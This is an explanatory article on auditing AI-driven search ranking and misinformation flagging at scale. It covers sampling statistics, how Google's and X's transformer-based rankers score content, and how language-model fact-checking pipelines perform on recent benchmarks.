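# Auditing AI-based search ranking and misinformation detection at scale

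## What is being audited and why nobody can check it all

Search engines and social networks use AI models to choose what people see. An audit is a planned test of what such a system does, run to support a stated conclusion about it. Researchers have published such audits for more than a decade. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) cites a review that found 62 articles on the subject since 2012, almost half of them about Google alone.

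The systems make three kinds of decision. In ranking, the system scores candidate pages or posts and shows them in order of score, as Google does with web pages and X does with its "For You" feed. In flagging, it marks a post or claim as probably false so that the platform can label it, show it lower, send it to a reviewer or remove it. A flag can take effect before anyone has reviewed the post. Outside the United States, Meta may temporarily lower a post in the feed because its software predicts misinformation, according to the company's *How fact checking works*. The newest kind is the AI-written answer, such as Google's AI Overviews, which its Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026).

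Much of this runs on transformers, the neural network design behind language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer first turns each word of a text into a list of numbers. It then compares every word with every other word to compute how much each one matters to the rest, and uses those weights to rewrite each word's list as a mix of all the lists. This step is called self-attention (*From Cognition to Computation*, 2024). After many rounds, the numbers for "bank" in "river bank" differ from those for "bank" in "bank loan". An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a whole text, or for a user, so that similar things lie close together. "Cheap flights" and "low-cost airfare" have no word in common, but their embeddings should be close, and a ranking system can use that closeness to match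 a query to a page.

Ranking systems that learn from data are hard to audit because nobody writes their preferences down. In January 2026 X published the code of a new feed-ranking system in which a transformer based on the Grok language model replaced hand-written rules, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026). Outsiders could read the old rules. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, noted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, and he judged the new release less transparent than it might first appear. In a transformer, a preference like that would be somewhere in the numbers the model learned from data, so auditors have to look for it in what the system shows people.

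### The arithmetic of scale

Google (2025) reported more than five trillion searches a year. If a person could check one search a minute, checking five trillion would take about 83 billion hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is full-time work for about 42 million people, roughly the population of Canada. The number of searches is probably higher now, because Google's figure rests on data from January 2025 and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reported that yearly growth in searches had reached its highest rate in five years.

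One minute per search is also optimistic. A results page holds several links and often an AI answer with several claims, and checking a single claim can mean calling sources, consulting public data and authenticating images. At an hour per search, the work would require 2.5 billion people.

Many people type the same query, so checking each distinct query once would reduce the work. The reduction is limited because the same query does not return the same page for everyone. Ulloa and colleagues distinguish two causes: personalisation, which adjusts results to things like location and browsing history, and randomisation, which produces differences even between users with identical browsing conditions.

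Social media has the same problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter at hundreds of billions of pieces. Meta's policy page *Misinformation* puts its review teams at over 15,000 people. If 15,000 reviewers each checked one post a minute for 500 hours a quarter, they would check 450 million posts, or about 0.2% of 200 billion, the lowest reading of "hundreds of billions".

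Professional fact-checkers are even scarcer. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) for the Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from 464 in 2024. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), on its EU disinformation commitments, lists four fact-checking partners for France and one for Finland. Once a fact-checker has rated a post false, Meta's software looks for identical and nearly identical posts, adds a notice to them and shows them lower in the feed. This is a sensible way to use scarce fact-checks, but an error in the rating or the matching is repeated just as widely.

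Users do little of the checking that auditors leave undone. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary clicked on a link inside it only 1% of the time. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to act as auditors. Over three workshops, the participants compared a keyword-based ranking system with a neural one and also examined a ranking that the researchers had deliberately manipulated. They came to trust the more convincing neural system, scrutinised it less and let manipulations pass. The group was small and drawn from one campus, but its members had come expressly to look for problems.

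### The basic measures in one example

Auditors therefore check a small sample and generalize from it to the rest. Suppose a platform has 100 million posts. An auditor draws 1,000 of them at random and asks experts to check each one. The auditor treats the experts' verdicts, called reference labels, as correct, then looks up which of the 1,000 the platform's system had flagged.

| | Experts: false | Experts: acceptable | Total |
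|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all posts that are false, here 10%. Recall is the share of false posts that the system caught: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flagged: 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are false: 80 of 120, or 67%. (When false posts are rarer, precision falls, even if recall and the false positive rate stay put.)

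The same 40 mistakes look minor as a false positive rate and serious as a lack of precision, so it matters which total a platform has divided by. Meta has published both kinds of figure for its enforcement as a whole, which covers far more than misinformation. It reported that it had incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. About one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook was therefore a mistake, and even 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million posts. Neither figure covers the violating posts that Meta missed, so an auditor also needs to know recall.

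A confidence interval shows how far a sample's estimate could be off by chance. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a share p measured on n items, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.10 and n = 1,000, the interval for the base rate is about 8% to 12%. Sampling works at this scale because the formula does not include the number of posts on the platform, so 1,000 checks would serve nearly as well for 100 billion posts as for 100 million. The recall estimate is less precise, with an interval of about 72% to 88%, because it uses only the 100 false posts.

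All of these measures count posts, but a post that nobody opens does little harm. Exposure is what people saw, counted in views, and the prevalence of a given kind of content is its share of those views. Suppose the 1,000 posts drew a million views between them. If the 20 missed false posts drew 100 views each, they account for 0.2% of the total. If one of them drew 50,000 instead, they account for about 5%, though recall is 80% in both cases. Ranking strongly affects exposure because people favour items near the top whatever their relevance, a habit known as position bias. Rezk and colleagues point to earlier work in which position bias turned slight differences in relevance into large differences in attention.

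The auditor could also use an AI judge, a language model that grades or labels another system's output. The judge could label millions of posts that the experts will never reach. It would make errors of its own, which the auditor can measure on the 1,000 posts with reference labels.

### Three questions that people confuse

Auditors may want to know how often the system errs overall, whether a particular decision was wrong, or what the system causes people to see or believe. People often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. For example, a screenshot of an absurd AI answer proves that one decision was wrong, but it is almost no evidence of the overall error rate.

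A random sample can estimate the overall rate, but only for the pool the auditor drew from. The AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times* on 4,326 searches built on a standard set of test questions. A Google spokesperson objected, as Chandler reports, that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." This is fair as a point about sampling, because test questions are not a random draw from real searches. The error rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

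The same sample is nearly useless to someone who wants to know whether the platform wrongly flagged their post. On the invented platform, a precision of 67% means that about two in three flags are correct, but the post's author can't tell from that whether theirs is one of them. The chance that their post was among the 1,000 is one in 100,000. Somebody has to check the post itself, which is the job of appeals and individual fact-checks.

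Measuring a system's effect calls for an experiment, because auditors need to know what would have happened without the system. Pew examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025 and found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. As EconoTimes points out, this does not establish that summaries halve the clicks. Summaries may appear more often on simple factual questions, where people would have clicked less anyway. Google has come closer to the needed experiment by comparing a group of users who saw AI Overviews with a group who did not. For the kinds of queries that bring up an overview, usage in large markets such as the United States and India was over 10% higher in the group that saw them. Google calls this an experiment but does not state whether it assigned people to the groups at random, and the difference can be read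 as causal only if it did. The comparison also measured how many searches people made, not what they came to believe, which is harder to measure.

### Why "false" is harder to label than "spam"

The discussion above assumes that the reference labels are correct. This is mostly reasonable for spam, which a reviewer can usually recognise from the post and the account, for example when an account sends the same link hundreds of times. But whether a claim is false depends on facts outside the post. Meta concedes in its policy that it cannot write a full list of prohibited misinformation, as it can for graphic violence. It instead defines misinformation as content with a claim that an authoritative third party has determined to be false.

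One difficulty is that a claim's truth can change. A post saying that a polling station is closed may be false at nine in the morning and true at noon, and an auditor who labels it a month later has to reconstruct what was true at the time. A small change in a claim's subject can also affect whether a platform allows it. Meta removes the claim that the polio vaccine does nothing to prevent polio but allows the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine does not stop people from catching COVID-19.

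Evidence can also be missing. Meta has a separate category, the "unverifiable rumour", which includes claims whose source is nearly impossible to trace and claims too vague to debunk. These rumours don't fit either column of the table above, and neither do jokes and exaggerations, which are literally untrue but mislead hardly anyone. Meta's fact-checkers choose among six ratings: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. An auditor who wants a single recall figure has to decide which of these count as "false", and reclassifying Missing Context can change the figure even if the system stays the same.

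Audits also depend on raters, whose labelling can change. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025. Meta attributed this apparent rise of roughly half to better reviewer training and changed review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Reviewers can see this kind of content in the picture, so I doubt that labels for contested factual claims are steadier. Published answer keys can be unreliable too. Google's other complaint about the Oumi test was that its question set contains wrong answers. If so, an audit using it would count some correct responses as errors.

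### Scalable oversight

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, call the general problem scalable oversight. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which gives the example of a cleaning robot. Its owner has no time to spend hours inspecting every room, but might combine a few thorough inspections with many quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a harder case, supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

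Rumours about polling stations are easy to check individually, but there are too many to check them all. An AI-written answer about a rare disease may be too difficult for the person checking it to assess. Alignment researchers have made progress on this oversight problem in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using the scalable oversight protocols these researchers have developed in production.

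## How transformer models rank search results and posts

Modern search engines rank pages in stages, because running their most accurate model on every page on the web for every query would take too long and cost too much. A fast method picks out a few hundred candidate pages, and a slower, more accurate one puts them in order. A page that the fast stage misses never reaches the slow one, however good it is, so an auditor who notices that a reliable page is missing from the results would want to know which stage lost it.

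### Dual encoders and cross-encoders

When someone searches for "can dogs eat grapes", the engine can use a dual encoder for the fast stage. This model turns the query and each page into embeddings separately. The engine computes and stores the page embeddings in advance, so at search time it only has to embed the query and compare it with the stored embeddings. To compare two embeddings, it multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds up the products. This total, called the dot product, is higher for closer matches.

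Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers. Here is a version with three, all invented, in which the query's embedding is (0.9, 0.7, 0.1).

| Page | Embedding | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| "Grapes can poison dogs" | (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.72 + 0.42 + 0.03 = 1.17 |
| "Grapes are a healthy treat for dogs" | (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.81 + 0.35 + 0.02 = 1.18 |
| "How to prune a grapevine" | (0.0, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.00 + 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.57 |

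The page on vines scores well below the other two. Those two nearly tie, with the false one slightly ahead, because both are about dogs eating grapes and these embeddings mostly capture a page's subject.

A cross-encoder takes the query and a page together as one text, so self-attention can compare every word of the query with every word of the page. This helps when details such as word order matter. "Flights from Paris to London" and "flights from London to Paris" contain the same words and may have very similar embeddings, but a cross-encoder can relate the "from" in the query to the "from" in the page. However, the model must run in full for every pair, so ranking 300 candidates takes 300 runs, none of which can start before the query arrives.

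A cross-encoder also ranks pages without looking up whether grapes are poisonous. It will rank the accurate page higher only if something in its training, such as scores from human raters, rewarded accurate pages.

### What the antitrust case revealed about Google

Google's version of this process became partly public through the antitrust case in which a US court found that the company had illegally maintained a search monopoly. One exhibit, the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), contains notes on Nayak's explanation of the ranking system to James Allan, an expert in the case.

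Google uses more than 100 raw signals, such as how many other pages link to a page. It combines them into top-level signals, then into a single score that sets the page's place among the ordinary links in the search results. Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals. The logarithms make it harder for one very large number to outweigh the rest, since going from 10 links to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Google also designs the signals to be monotonic, so that raising a signal always moves the ranking in the same direction.

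During the call, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into a search window and opened an internal debugging tool. The tool showed how Google had expanded the query, for example by rewriting "umass" as "University of Massachusetts". It also showed a table of the ten links with their total scores and their scores on each top-level signal. An engineer can compare any two links to see which signals separate them. Outsiders can't tell from the results whether a dubious page outranks a sound one because it matches the query better, draws more clicks or has a higher quality score, but an auditor with this tool could.

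Google's traditional approach resembled Okapi BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, with extra weight for rare words. Google later added machine-learned signals, including a dual encoder called RankEmbed. According to the call notes, RankEmbed is extremely fast and works well on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones. Google trained it on a sample from one month of searches, which would contain few examples of any rare query. This weakness could also affect answers in Google's Gemini app, because Google finds pages to base them on with FastSearch, a product the notes cite as proof of RankEmbed's quality.

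DeepRank builds on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Search engineers commonly use BERT models as cross-encoders, though DeepRank may take in text differently. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output down into signals that resembled traditional ranking signals, and that combining the two sets improved results. So a ranking system that uses a transformer can still be partly readable to engineers who can break down its output.

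Navboost is a much simpler system, a large table that counts how often users click on a particular page for a particular query, by location and device type, over the most recent 13 months. A page about this morning's rumour has almost no click history, so its ranking depends mostly on other signals.

### Why Google says it doesn't simply predict clicks

Nayak said that Google avoids ranking results by a model's prediction of which link people will click, because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for a good experience. Links have also been open to manipulation. Advertisers once built large sites full of useless content to exploit Google's signals and collect traffic, and Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response.

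Clicks are also misleading when nobody is cheating. One early Google signal compared how many times a link had appeared with how many times people had clicked on it. For the query "currency conversion", a reasonable page in first place collects clicks partly because it is first. A system that learns from those clicks will keep it there even if the page in second place is better. This is the position bias described earlier, and a Google engineer later built a version of the signal that corrected for it.

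Google nevertheless learns from user behaviour on an enormous scale. The speaker in an internal Google presentation, *Logging & Ranking*, told colleagues that learning from logs was "the main mechanism behind ranking" and that RankEmbed and DeepRank both relied on it. This is compatible with what Nayak said, because Google doesn't treat a click as a vote. It starts with a small set of results whose quality it already knows, for example from human ratings, and studies how users respond to the good and bad ones. It then uses those patterns to guess the quality of everything else. The speaker explained that if someone clicks on three results, all three were probably bad, because the query was hard.

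The method should work better for usefulness than for truth. People who can't find a train time keep searching, and the logs record those searches. But someone who believes a false claim that grapes are a healthy treat for dogs leaves as satisfied as someone who read the truth.

In the best-known case, Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" was reported to lead to a Holocaust denier. Google changed its systems so that reliable results would appear first. Nayak contrasted the query with "Michael Jordan", for which a search engine has good reason to show a variety of pages. Seeking the same variety for the Holocaust query could put denial on the first page. Someone at Google had to decide that the two queries needed different treatment, and click data alone probably could not have shown this.

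In January 2025 Nayak also said that Google was rethinking search from the ground up, with large language models playing a more prominent role in retrieving, ranking and displaying results. Computing time was one constraint. Some of the change was visible to users by September 2025, when the remedies ruling in the antitrust case *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) described AI Overviews and a newer feature called AI Mode. People were asking longer questions in AI Mode than in traditional search. Longer questions are more likely to be rare, so if that habit spreads, there will be more searches on which RankEmbed can perform poorly and for which Navboost has few clicks to count.

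Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data. The order is meant to promote competition, so it doesn't directly help academic auditors. But Nayak argued that even a few hundred pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate certain Google signals and train a model on them. Google was resisting demands to share data at the time, so it had a reason to make copying sound easy. If he was right, though, auditors could build rough copies of those signals and use them to look for likely failures.

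### How X scores a post

X's "For You" feed uses the user's own history in place of a typed query. The documentation that X (2026) published with its May code describes two sources of candidate posts. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other, part of a system called Phoenix, searches posts from all other accounts with a two-tower model, also called a dual encoder. One tower embeds the user's characteristics and past engagement, the other embeds posts, and Phoenix retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's.

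A transformer adapted from the Grok-1 language model then takes the user's history and the candidate posts together, much as a cross-encoder takes a query and a page. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August 2026 version of the code, a request gathers a few thousand posts, 50 remain after scoring, and the user gets 35. The other 15 are spares, because a later safety check will remove some posts.

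The transformer doesn't predict whether a post is relevant. It predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author, report it and so on. The May documentation lists 15 such actions, and the August code has about 60 predictions. The system then combines them:

Final Score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

X gives positive weights to actions it wants to encourage and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. X withheld the weights in January, citing security, and published them in August. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234.

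The table below compares two posts about the same polling station, one falsely claiming that it has closed and the other correctly stating that it is open. The weights are X's, but the probabilities are invented and the table leaves out all other actions.

| Action | Weight | False post: probability | Contribution | True post: probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
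| Reply | 5 | 0.03 | 0.150 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.004 | 0.080 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0004 | −0.094 | 0.00005 | −0.012 |
| **Score** | | | **0.156** | | **0.098** |

The false post ranks higher because it is more likely to start an argument, even though this user would be more likely to like the true one. If the predicted chance of a report rose from 4 in 10,000 to about 6.5 in 10,000, the true post would rank higher.

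The formula has no term for accuracy. A post's truth affects its score only if it changes what people do and the model has learned to predict that change. A true post that infuriates people and is likely to be reported gets the same penalty as a false one. X has other software that scans posts for spam and rule violations, and filters that remove some posts altogether. These filters, rather than the ranking formula, may remove a false post from the feed.

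*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports the post has already received, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as many people concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5 when the weights came out. Reports have a large weight because they are so rare that they would otherwise barely affect the score. A coordinated campaign of reports could still hurt a post by other routes, such as moderation or the model's later training.

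X has in effect confirmed that the weight it gave to replies helped spread posts designed to provoke anger. After a study found that the feed favoured such posts, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause and that the company had known angry replies were spreading them. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Engadget, 2026) reproduces his post. X had since raised the weight of replies to friends' posts, and Bier said that the feed now showed far less of this material, though Engadget's reporter was not convinced.

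### Testing one post at a time

X's ranking transformer masks attention so that each candidate post can draw on the user's history but not on the other candidates. Without the mask, a post's score could depend on the other candidates, and an auditor could never be sure whether a post had scored badly because of its content or because of the other posts. X added the mask to make scores consistent and reusable, but it also makes auditing easier. An auditor with access to the model could hold one user's history fixed, score a false post and then a true one, and attribute the whole difference in score to the posts.

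The result would hold for that user only, so the auditor would have to repeat the test over a sample of histories. And the score is not yet a place in the feed. Several hand-written steps come after it, and some of them do depend on the other posts:

- If an author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, down to a floor of 25%.
- Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. If the false post above came from a stranger and the true one from a followed account, the false one would still win, by 0.117 to 0.098.
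- Another step penalises posts that are too similar to one another.
- One post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, itself with fewer than 1,000 views, can get a lift to around the fifteenth place.

That lift can mislead auditors who publish test posts from new accounts, because X may favor those posts over the same words from an established author. Refreshing the feed can also mislead them. X keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, so an auditor who reloads the page ten times in that window may be measuring the same set of candidates each time. Results also depend on whether the test account follows the author. In the August code, following an author removes 26 of the checks that can hide a post, so X may show a post to followers and hide it from everyone else.

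### Is the new code more transparent than the old?

X, then called Twitter, first published ranking code in 2023. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, says the old code calculated a post's score from the number of likes, shares and replies it had received. The new code, he says, relies on Grok's prediction of how likely you are to like and share the post.

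The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* describes Twitter's 2023 ranking formula, which, like X's new one, multiplied predicted probabilities from machine-learned models by fixed weights. The two systems differ more in what goes into the models. The old system used hundreds of hand-made features, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. X says it has eliminated all of them, along with most of its rules of thumb, and that the transformer now works out relevance from what users have done.

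Gregor Wiedemann's objection to the new release, published by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, is based on this change. He pointed to the preference for Musk's posts and to measurements in the older code that favoured Republican over Democratic posts. He argues that the new model has instead learned that posts with many likes and replies interest people. Insults and disinformation get quick reactions, he says, so Musk would no longer need to tell a programmer to favour any posts.

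A learned bias is harder to define than a written rule. If the model predicts unusually many replies to Musk's posts, the prediction may be accurate, since he does get a lot of replies. To separate favouritism from accurate prediction, an auditor would have to compare predicted with actual replies, both for Musk and for comparable accounts. This requires access to the live model and its data, not just the code.

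The first release of 2026 fell far short of allowing this. It lacked the scoring weights, the training data, the trained model and any code for advertising, according to PPC Land. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases offer "a pretense" of transparency because nobody could use them for real auditing. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted the training data, since a model that learns from biased data may be biased however carefully its designers build it.

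X has since answered part of this criticism. In May it added a small trained model, with two transformer layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, that outsiders can run from retrieval to ranking. The model shows how the system works, but its predictions about a false post could differ greatly from the live system's. The August release added the weights, the filters and much else, making the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

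X argues for openness on the grounds that people should be able to check the feed for themselves. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, listed questions such as "Is X fair?" and wrote that "we want the public to be able to answer these themselves". X also began testing a tool that lets regular posters download a file showing whether X has labeled their account or posts. Coleman has invited outsiders to propose changes to the code. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reads the release as a response to growing criticism over misinformation and hidden influence on users.

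Outsiders can use published weights to check some of X's claims and to follow its priorities over time. Bier described the change to replies as a "15x boost", but the code shows that X added 15 to a weight of 5, which quadrupled it, and only for original posts by people who follow the user back. Under the 2023 figures in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a predicted reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. In August 2026 it counted as much as ten likes. Google has published nothing comparable for search, and Engadget described X as the only major social network to have opened any of its recommendation code.

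X has not released the live transformer's weights, the numbers it learned in training. X says that outside researchers with early access trained and ran the Phoenix scorer, but a model they trained would have its own weights, which could carry different biases from X's. An anonymous guide to the August release, *What's missing*, lists the live model's weights among the things X still withholds, along with the ad auction and several of the thresholds for judging how severe a violation is.

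Outsiders also can't tell from a public repository whether X runs the same code on its own servers, so auditors who work only from the published code have to assume that it does. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to verify that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

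## How automated systems flag false claims

X's ranking formula has no term for accuracy, so a platform that wants to limit false claims needs separate software to find them. Older systems classified posts by their wording. Researchers trained models on claims that fact-checkers had rated, and the models learned which features went with falsehood, such as capital letters, exclamation marks and emotional language. One of these models agreed with fact-checkers on about 90% of tweets about COVID-19, according to Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*, but such models transfer poorly to other topics and platforms. Calmly worded false claims also contain few of the features these models detect. Newer systems compare claims with evidence.

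### One post, step by step

Suppose someone posts: "Vets won't tell you this, but grapes are a healthy treat for dogs. Bella has a bowl every day!"

A language model first looks for a checkable claim. The remark about vets is too vague, and no outsider can verify what Bella eats, so the model keeps the claim about grapes and rewrites it as a sentence that makes sense without the rest of the post. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann et al., 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this kind of rewriting when building a test set from fact-checkers' articles.

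Mistakes at this step carry through to the verdict. A post that repeats the grape claim to warn against it contains the same words as a post that recommends grapes. "The minister says grapes are safe" makes two claims, one about what the minister said and one about grapes, and one can be true while the other is false. A joke may look like a sincere claim once the model removes its context. Some sentences are also ambiguous, such as "Mark Carney is prime minister," which is true only of Canada. Dorsaf Sallami, a researcher quoted by Gavi, is training a model to ask the user for more information in such cases.

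Next, the system checks whether a fact-checker has already dealt with the claim. It turns the claim into an embedding and looks for fact-checks with similar embeddings. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this with 24,451 summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). The right article was among the top three results for 96% of claims. This is close to a best case, because every claim had an article in the database and the researchers searched using PolitiFact's own wording of the claim.

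Two texts can have similar embeddings but make different claims, like the pages about dogs and grapes in the ranking example. A second model therefore needs to process the post and the fact-check together before the platform applies the fact-check's rating to the post.

The grape claim has probably been fact-checked already, but a claim that a polling station closed ten minutes ago has not, so the system has to find evidence itself. A language model writes a search query, reads the results, and decides whether to open a page, search again or stop. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to make these decisions, and it used about nine searches and page visits per claim.

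Automated systems lose much of their accuracy when they have to find their own evidence. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) cite earlier results in which language models reached 54–73% accuracy with evidence they had found themselves and over 81% with evidence that people had picked. They turned the published guidelines of fact-checkers at the news agency AFP into instructions that a model could consult as it worked. On 491 real claims, this raised accuracy by two to five percentage points, mostly through better searching, and the best model reached 76.9%.

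The model then reads the evidence and gives a verdict. Wang, Qiu and colleagues use four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. "Conflicting evidence" means that credible sources disagree and nothing resolves the disagreement. A claim marked "not enough information" may still be true. If a platform treats this verdict as a flag, it will penalise people who post about the polling station before the council's website mentions it. Dubawa, a fact-checking bot on WhatsApp run by a Nigerian nonprofit, instead tells users that the evidence is insufficient, and the nonprofit's journalists can then investigate.

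A genuine photograph of a flood is misleading if the post places the flood in the wrong country, so Rothermel and colleagues score whether an image is authentic separately from whether it shows what the post says it shows. Almost every model they tested did worst on video claims, though most of the models received only five still frames and a transcript. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a checking system live on X for three months. They found that raters preferred its notes to human ones overall, but it had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

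In the *VeriTaS* tests, only GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 were noticeably worse on claims in languages other than English. However, many of those claims are in Spanish and Hindi, so the average could hide poor results in smaller languages. Systems also have fewer existing fact-checks to match with posts in those smaller languages.

Finally, the platform acts on the flagging model's output. The model typically gives each post a score, and the platform sets a threshold for each response, from human review to removal.

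### Why most flags can be wrong

If 0.5% of a million posts are false, a system with 90% recall catches 4,500 of the 5,000 false posts. With a false positive rate of 2%, it also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 acceptable posts. Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flagged posts are false, so the precision is about 18%, and more than four in five flags are mistakes.

The cause is the low base rate. If the base rate on the hypothetical platform in the first section were 0.5% instead of 10%, precision would fall from 67% to about 8%.

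Raising the threshold produces fewer wrongful flags but more missed falsehoods. The middle row of the table shows the system described above, and the other two rows show how the same model might perform at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | False posts caught | False posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 8% | 4,850 | 150 | 79,600 | 6% |
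| Middle | 90% | 2% | 4,500 | 500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 995 | 75% |

The right threshold depends on what a flag does. If it sends a post to a reviewer, the threshold in the middle row works quite well, because reviewers read 24,400 posts instead of a million and still see 90% of the false ones. If it removes the post, the same threshold would delete 19,900 acceptable posts.

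Meta chose to move towards a higher threshold for removing posts in January 2025. Mark Zuckerberg argued that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people, and his policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Meta would "require a much higher degree of confidence" before taking content down, as Engadget's *Meta is ditching third-party fact checkers on Facebook, Instagram* reports. The change applied to Meta's rules in general, not just those on misinformation. Unless the models improved at the same time, it must have let more violating posts through.

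A platform can also improve precision by checking posts that are more likely to be false. X users often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample and rated 51.4% of those true. If about half of the posts that people ask about are false, the system in the middle row would have a precision of about 98% on them. The same system could therefore be dependable when users ask it about a post, even if most of the posts it flags when scanning the whole feed are true.

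### How well language models check facts now

The best-known figure for how often Grok agrees with human fact-checkers is out of date. *@Grok Is This True?* found, using 100 posts, that Grok's answers on X in 2025 agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite newer figures from the same research, based on 188 posts, in which agreement was 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. The gap shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, but more than half of that change came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other.

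Those answers came from Grok-3, an older model. For early 2026, Wack and Warren asked another AI system, Perplexity, to judge a sample of the same posts. It agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This suggests Grok wasn't answering at random, but both systems could have made the same mistakes.

The *VeriTaS* tests are more informative about accuracy. Rothermel and colleagues used 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Half were acceptable and half were false or misleading. Fact-checkers rarely write about true claims, so AI models produced nearly all of the acceptable ones by correcting false ones. The tested models could not use sources published after the claim.

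| Model | Accuracy without web search | Accuracy with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.3% | 59.6% |

Companies have released newer models since, so the best accuracy today is probably higher.

Accuracy alone can be a poor guide to which model to use. Each model gave a score from −1 for false or misleading to +1 for acceptable, and an unsure answer near zero counted as wrong. The researchers also measured squared error, which penalizes a confident mistake much more than an unsure answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Gemini 3 Flash on squared error, both with and without search, although Gemini had the higher accuracy.

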